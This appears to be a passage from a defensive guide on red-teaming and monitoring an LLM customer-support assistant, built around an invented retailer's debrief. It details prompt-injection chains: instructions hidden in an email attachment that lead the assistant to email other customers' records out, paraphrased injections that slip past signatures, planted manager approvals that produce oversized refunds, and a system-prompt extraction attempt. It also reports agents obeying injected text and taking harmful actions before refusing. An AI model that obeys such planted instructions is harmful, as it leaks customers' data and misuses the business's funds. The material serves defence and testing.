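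Teams can automate part of the retesting by saving the log records from each red-team run and running the current rules on them whenever someone edits a rule. This takes little effort and quickly shows when an edit has broken a rule. It won't catch a change in the application's log format, because the saved records are in the old format. To catch that, someone has to repeat the attack step in the live application.

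Microsoft recommends repeating the original attacks at each scheduled test and adding ones that researchers have developed since. Repeating the original attacks shows whether a fix has stopped working, while the new ones may reveal gaps that were there all along. The team should report the two results separately, because a harder set of attacks could otherwise look like a decline in the defences.

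## A worked debrief of an attack on a support assistant

The retailer and all the results in this example are invented. The retailer sells household goods online and uses an LLM assistant to answer customers' emails. The assistant can query the order database, send replies and issue refunds. Replies wait in a queue for 30 minutes so that staff can cancel any that contain mistakes.

The red team attacked a copy of the assistant that had the same settings as the live one but used made-up customer records. They ran each attack step 20 times. The teams had agreed beforehand to call a step detected if at least 18 of its runs triggered an informative alert within 15 minutes.

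### The two attacks

In chain A, an outsider steals other customers' data. The attacker emails a complaint and attaches a document containing instructions for the assistant (A1). The assistant queries other customers' orders (A2) and emails the records to the attacker (A3).

In chain B, a dishonest customer who wants money emails a demand containing a well-known injection phrase (B1), then rewords it (B2). The assistant then refunds an order that nobody returned (B3). The customer also asks for the system prompt, hoping to learn the refund limits, but a guardrail blocks the request (B4). Finally, the customer sends 200 refund requests in ten minutes (B5).

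Researchers have carried out similar attacks. Zenity's *AgentFlayer* describes a replica of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey built with Copilot Studio. One email made the replica send the attacker a complete file of account owners. Another made it send dozens of customer records, as many as fitted in the reply. No employee had to click on anything. Tenable got a Copilot Studio agent to disclose several customers' records, including card details, and to give away a holiday.

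*Data Exfiltration via Agent Tools in Copilot Studio*, PromptRiskDB's copy of the ATLAS entry on Zenity's attack, divides the attack into 14 steps, many of which come before any customer data moves. The researchers first sent emails to find out whether an agent was reading the inbox, then sent more to learn which files and tools it had. In Chain A, the attacker already knows the assistant's tools and skips these emails, so a real attack might give the blue team more chances to notice it.

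The success of such attacks depends heavily on the model. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked a simulated customer-service agent that could send email, change orders, and issue refunds or store credit. The user was the attacker in direct attacks, while in indirect attacks the user made a harmless request and the attacker's text was in a stored record or a tool's description. The table gives success rates for three of the models.

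| | Acts on another customer's account (indirect) | Discloses personal data (indirect) | Issues improper refunds or credit (indirect) | Issues improper refunds or credit (direct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 43% | 18% | 95% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 100% | 41% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in Claude Code | 0% | 0% | 18% | 0% |

All three models have newer successors, and some of the percentages probably come from as few as six tasks. The researchers developed the attacks against GPT-5.1, which may partly explain why they worked better on another GPT model than on Claude. Still, changing the model could stop an attack step, or bring it back, without any change in the monitoring. To get 20 runs of each step, the retailer's red team sent the tool calls for A2, A3 and B3 by hand whenever the assistant ignored the injection.

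### The outcomes

| Step | Full alert | Weak alert | Log only | Nothing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** Instructions arrive in an attachment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | Missed (INCOMPLETE) |
| **A2** The assistant queries other customers' orders | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | Partial (NO RULE) |
| **A3** The assistant emails the records out | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | Partial (LATE) |
| **B1** An email contains known attack wording | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Detected |
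| **B2** An email contains a paraphrase | 3 | 0 | 17 | 0 | Partial (NO RULE) |
| **B3** The assistant issues an improper refund | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | Missed (INCOMPLETE) |
| **B4** A guardrail refuses to reveal the system prompt | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | Partial (NO RULE), blocked |
| **B5** A customer sends a burst of requests | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Detected |

The total is two detected, four partial and two missed.

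At A1, the mail log contains the attachment's name and size but not its text, and the application deletes the file after reading it. At A2, the database log lists every customer whose orders the assistant looked up, but no rule reads that log. The alerts at A3 contain everything an analyst needs, but mail logs take four hours to reach the monitoring system. Chain A therefore raised no full alert, and the blue team first learned of the theft four hours after the data left.

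Chain B is harder to detect than it appears. B1 raised an alert every time, but only because the email contained a phrase from an existing signature. A customer who paraphrases that phrase will probably avoid the alert, and the refund at B3 then leaves nothing for the blue team to find.

B1 and B2 are groups of variants of the same step. The organisers listed them separately because they expected the signature to perform differently on them. Combining them would give 23 alerts in 40 runs and a total of one detected, four partial and two missed steps. Either way of counting is acceptable if the teams choose it before the test.

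The alert at B5 depends on the number of emails from one sender, so rewording the emails does not affect it. The red team ran B5 last and from a separate account so that the burst would not interfere with other steps, as it did in Maiorano's test.

### Two disputed entries

The blue team wanted to mark B3 as partial. The assistant doesn't log its refund calls, but the payment company's ledger listed all 20 refunds, with the time, amount and order number. To settle the question, the teams gave the day's ledger to an analyst who hadn't seen the red team's notes. The ledger contained 340 refunds, and the analyst couldn't tell which were improper because every entry named the same service account and none included the customer's email or showed whether the goods had come back. The teams kept B3 as missed but changed its reason code from NO RECORD to INCOMPLETE.

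Refunds are difficult to judge from a ledger because proper and improper refunds use the same tool call, and models also have trouble judging them. Chen and colleagues also gave their agents six kinds of harmful request without any disguise. The agents refused five kinds every time, but some complied with requests for improper refunds or credit up to 25% of the time. In another test, a customer asked for a small credit for a late delivery. The attacker had planted a manager's approval for $300 in the order's notes, and Gemini 3 Pro granted $325, although the company's limit was $100.

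Both teams objected to the proposed outcome for B4. The blue team wanted to mark it as detected because the guardrail had refused all 20 requests. The red team wanted to mark it as missed because the network monitoring reads only status codes and had shown 20 normal responses, as it would have in Maiorano's test. Nobody had received an alert, but the guardrail's log contained each request and the reason for refusing it, so an analyst could reconstruct the step. The teams marked B4 as partial and recorded the block separately.

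They also checked that the assistant had not carried out the request before refusing it. Chen and colleagues found that some agents refused only after carrying out a harmful action. One wrote forbidden text into a customer's record, then told the user it could not help. The researchers think this happens when an agent sends several tool calls at once, before considering the effect of each. The retailer's traces showed that the guardrail had stopped every request before it reached the model, so the model could not have called a tool.

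Customers sometimes ask the assistant about its instructions out of curiosity, and an alert each time would be a nuisance. The application's owner therefore accepted the gap at B4, and the step remains classified as partial.

### Choosing repairs for six days

The detection team has six working days before its next project. It considered five repairs:

| Repair | Days | Expected result | Steps newly detected per day |
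|---|---|---|---|
| Alert on queries outside the current customer's records | 2 | A2 detected | 0.5 |
| Log refund calls and check them | 3 | B3 detected | 0.33 |
| Speed up alerts on outgoing email | 1 | A3 detected | 1 |
| Log and scan attachments | 8 | A1 partial | 0 |
| Add signatures for the paraphrases | 1 | B2 detected, but uncertain | Between 0 and 1 |

The email alert ranks first by steps per day, but it can only report data that has already left. Zenity estimates that its replica could leak about 100 rows of data in one email. If an attacker sends a single injection, the retailer loses those records whether the alert comes after four hours or 15 minutes, so the faster alert helps only if the attacker continues.

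The query rule prevents more harm because it fires while the stolen records are still in the reply queue. If the alert arrives within 15 minutes of the query, an analyst has at least another 15 minutes to cancel the email. But a retailer whose assistant replied within seconds, as Zenity's replica did, would need a rule that also paused outgoing email automatically.

The teams put the query rule first, the refund check second and the email alert third. The refund check comes before the email alert because B3 leaves no usable record, so the retailer can't tell whether customers are already exploiting it. The three repairs take exactly six days. If the work overruns, the teams will postpone the email alert.

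Choosing by steps per day could have produced a worse plan. If the team had assumed the new signatures would work, it would have started with the email alert and the signatures, then added the query rule. Those three fixes would have taken four days, leaving too little time for the refund check.

#### Why the signatures are uncertain

An engineer could write signatures for the 17 paraphrases that raised no alert, but B2 counts as detected only if the rules also recognise new ones. The filter in Maiorano's test missed nearly every paraphrase. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports a better result for a system that combined text patterns with a method that allows for substitutions. The system caught 22 of 30 paraphrased injections in business documents that its developers had held out for testing. The Wilson interval is 56% to 86%, so even this system would probably fall short of the retailer's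 90% standard. It caught all six attempts to steal data, but only one of six requests for the system prompt.

Some evidence also favours signatures. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections it identified on web pages. The search relied on known indicators, so it may have missed unusual wordings, and many of the injections were website owners' attempts to protect their content or identify bots. Even so, writing signatures for the common templates could stop many copied attacks and would be a sensible use of a spare day, although it probably wouldn't change the outcome of B2.

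#### Why the attachments have to wait

The attachment repair takes longer than the team has. It would also raise A1 only to partial, because the team plans to log the scanner's verdicts without sending alerts. The system in *Beyond Pattern Matching* flagged 2 of 20 harmless documents. If the retailer's scanner flagged harmless attachments at that rate, 300 attachments a day would produce about 30 false alerts. With a sample of only 20, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 30%, so the team needs to test a scanner on its own customers' attachments before it can decide whether alerts are practical.

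A1 also matters less once the query rule works, because the attack still requires the assistant to look up other customers' orders, whether the attacker hides the instructions in an attachment, a photograph or the email itself.

#### Why an alert and not a block

The developers asked why the assistant could open other customers' orders at all. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) discusses a similar chatbot for a furniture shop, which does only what customers could do themselves on the website. The paper warns that a customer could make a poorly built chatbot try to act on someone else's order. Strictly limiting the assistant's access in the order database to the current customer's orders would prevent A2.

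This retailer sells many gifts, though, and people who receive them contact support about orders placed in the buyer's name. A strict limit would stop the assistant from helping them. The developers plan to give gift recipients access to the relevant order and block everything else, but this will take several weeks, and the retailer will rely on the alert until then.

Blocking single actions may not be enough, because each action in such an attack can look normal. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on a finance assistant in which the attacker changes the description of an approved tool. The assistant then sends a summary of 30 unpaid invoices along with an ordinary request. Everything it does is within its permissions, and the default settings may raise no alert. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports a similar test on ServiceNow, a platform for business workflows.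 Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni planted an instruction in a support ticket. The agent that read the ticket got other agents to look up someone else's data and email it out, which also looked normal. Microsoft recommends alerts for when an agent departs from its usual behaviour, such as by making unusual queries. The retailer's rule is a simple version of this.

Microsoft also recommends human approval for actions with serious effects. Costello thinks approval is the only real fix for the ServiceNow problem, but admits it would defeat much of the purpose of automation. The retailer could require approval for large refunds. But most of its refunds are small, and someone who had to approve hundreds of them a day would be unlikely to examine each one carefully, so the refund check would still be necessary.

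### The first entry on the list

This is the full entry for the query rule:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Gap | No rule checks whether the assistant queries orders that belong to someone other than the customer who wrote in (NO RULE). |
| Cause | Developers created the query log to find software faults, and nobody considered it for security monitoring. |
| Evidence | The 20 run records for A2, the matching query-log entries, and a list of the alert queues searched |
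| Affected steps | A2. An alert would also give analysts a chance to stop A3. |
| Possible harm | A stranger receives customers' names, addresses and order histories, and can repeat the attack. |
| Proposed rule | Compare the customer number in each query with the account linked to the sender's email address. If they differ, raise an alert with both customer numbers, the conversation identifier and a link to the queued reply. |
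| Owner | A named detection engineer, with a named developer to answer questions about the log |
| Work and deadline | Two days, by 11 December 2026 |
| Passing test | Full alerts within 15 minutes in at least 18 of 20 runs, each with a different unseen variant, and no more than ten false alerts a week on four weeks of stored queries |
| Risk of the repair | Analysts may get used to closing alerts about gift orders and overlook a real attack. |
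| Accepted risk | The rule will miss an attacker who takes over a customer's email account and asks only for that customer's orders. The head of customer service accepts this until March 2027. |

The link to the queued reply is the most useful detail in the alert. Without it, an analyst might spend most of the remaining 15 minutes looking for the email to cancel.

### The retest

After the team finished all three repairs, a red-team member who had not seen the new rules chose 20 new variants for each step and ran each once. For A2, these included requests for orders by postcode and requests spread over several emails. For B3, the tester adapted some of the 100 attack scripts in *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), which cover ten common customer-service situations. Those scripts contain only what a customer might type, so the tester also planted false approvals in the order notes,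 as Chen and colleagues had done.

| Repair | Full alerts within 15 minutes | Wilson interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query rule (A2) | 19 of 20 | 76% to 99% | Detected |
| Refund check (B3) | 20 of 20 | 84% to 100% | Detected |
| Faster email alerts (A3) | 15 of 20 | 53% to 89% | Partial |

The false approvals did not affect the refund check because it does not use the order notes. It compares each refund with the retailer's limits and the warehouse's list of returned goods, which customers cannot edit.

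The query rule missed one variant, which asked for the average value of the last 50 orders. The assistant's query contained no customer number, so the rule had nothing to compare. That average would reveal little, but an attacker could use the same kind of query to get more sensitive data. The engineer added this to the list as a separate gap.

The email repair failed the test, and bad luck is unlikely to explain it because the whole interval lies below 90%. All five late alerts concerned emails with attachments. These pass through a second mail server, and the engineer had sped up only the first server's logs. A3 went back on the list with the record "15 full alerts, 5 LATE" and a much narrower description of the gap.

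The two passes are less certain than the failure. A rule that worked only 80% of the time would still have about a one-in-five chance of raising at least 18 alerts in 20 runs. The query rule's interval includes 80%, and the refund check's excludes it only narrowly. The team accepted both results because it had set the standard in advance, and it plans to add 20 more variants at the next scheduled test.

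After the retest, the total is four detected (A2, B1, B3 and B5), three partial (A3, B2 and B4) and one missed (A1).

The query rule also creates work for the analysts. On four weeks of stored queries, it raised 24 alerts, or six a week, and the team found a harmless explanation for every one. Most came from gift recipients, and a few from couples who shared an account. The assistant answers about 7,000 emails a week, so roughly 1 in 1,200 causes a false alert. Each alert takes five minutes, which adds up to half an hour a week, and the analysts can easily manage that.

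The bigger danger is that the people reviewing the alerts stop expecting a real attack. If one happens each year, they will also see more than 300 false alerts that year. The engineer therefore gave higher priority to any conversation in which the assistant opens the records of two or more other customers. None of the 24 false alerts met that condition.

The team has no such figure for the refund check, because the application had never logged refund calls. Customer-service staff sometimes refund a broken item without asking for it back, and if the assistant does the same, the warehouse will have no return to match the refund. The team will count the false alerts for four weeks before deciding whether the check needs an exception for broken items.
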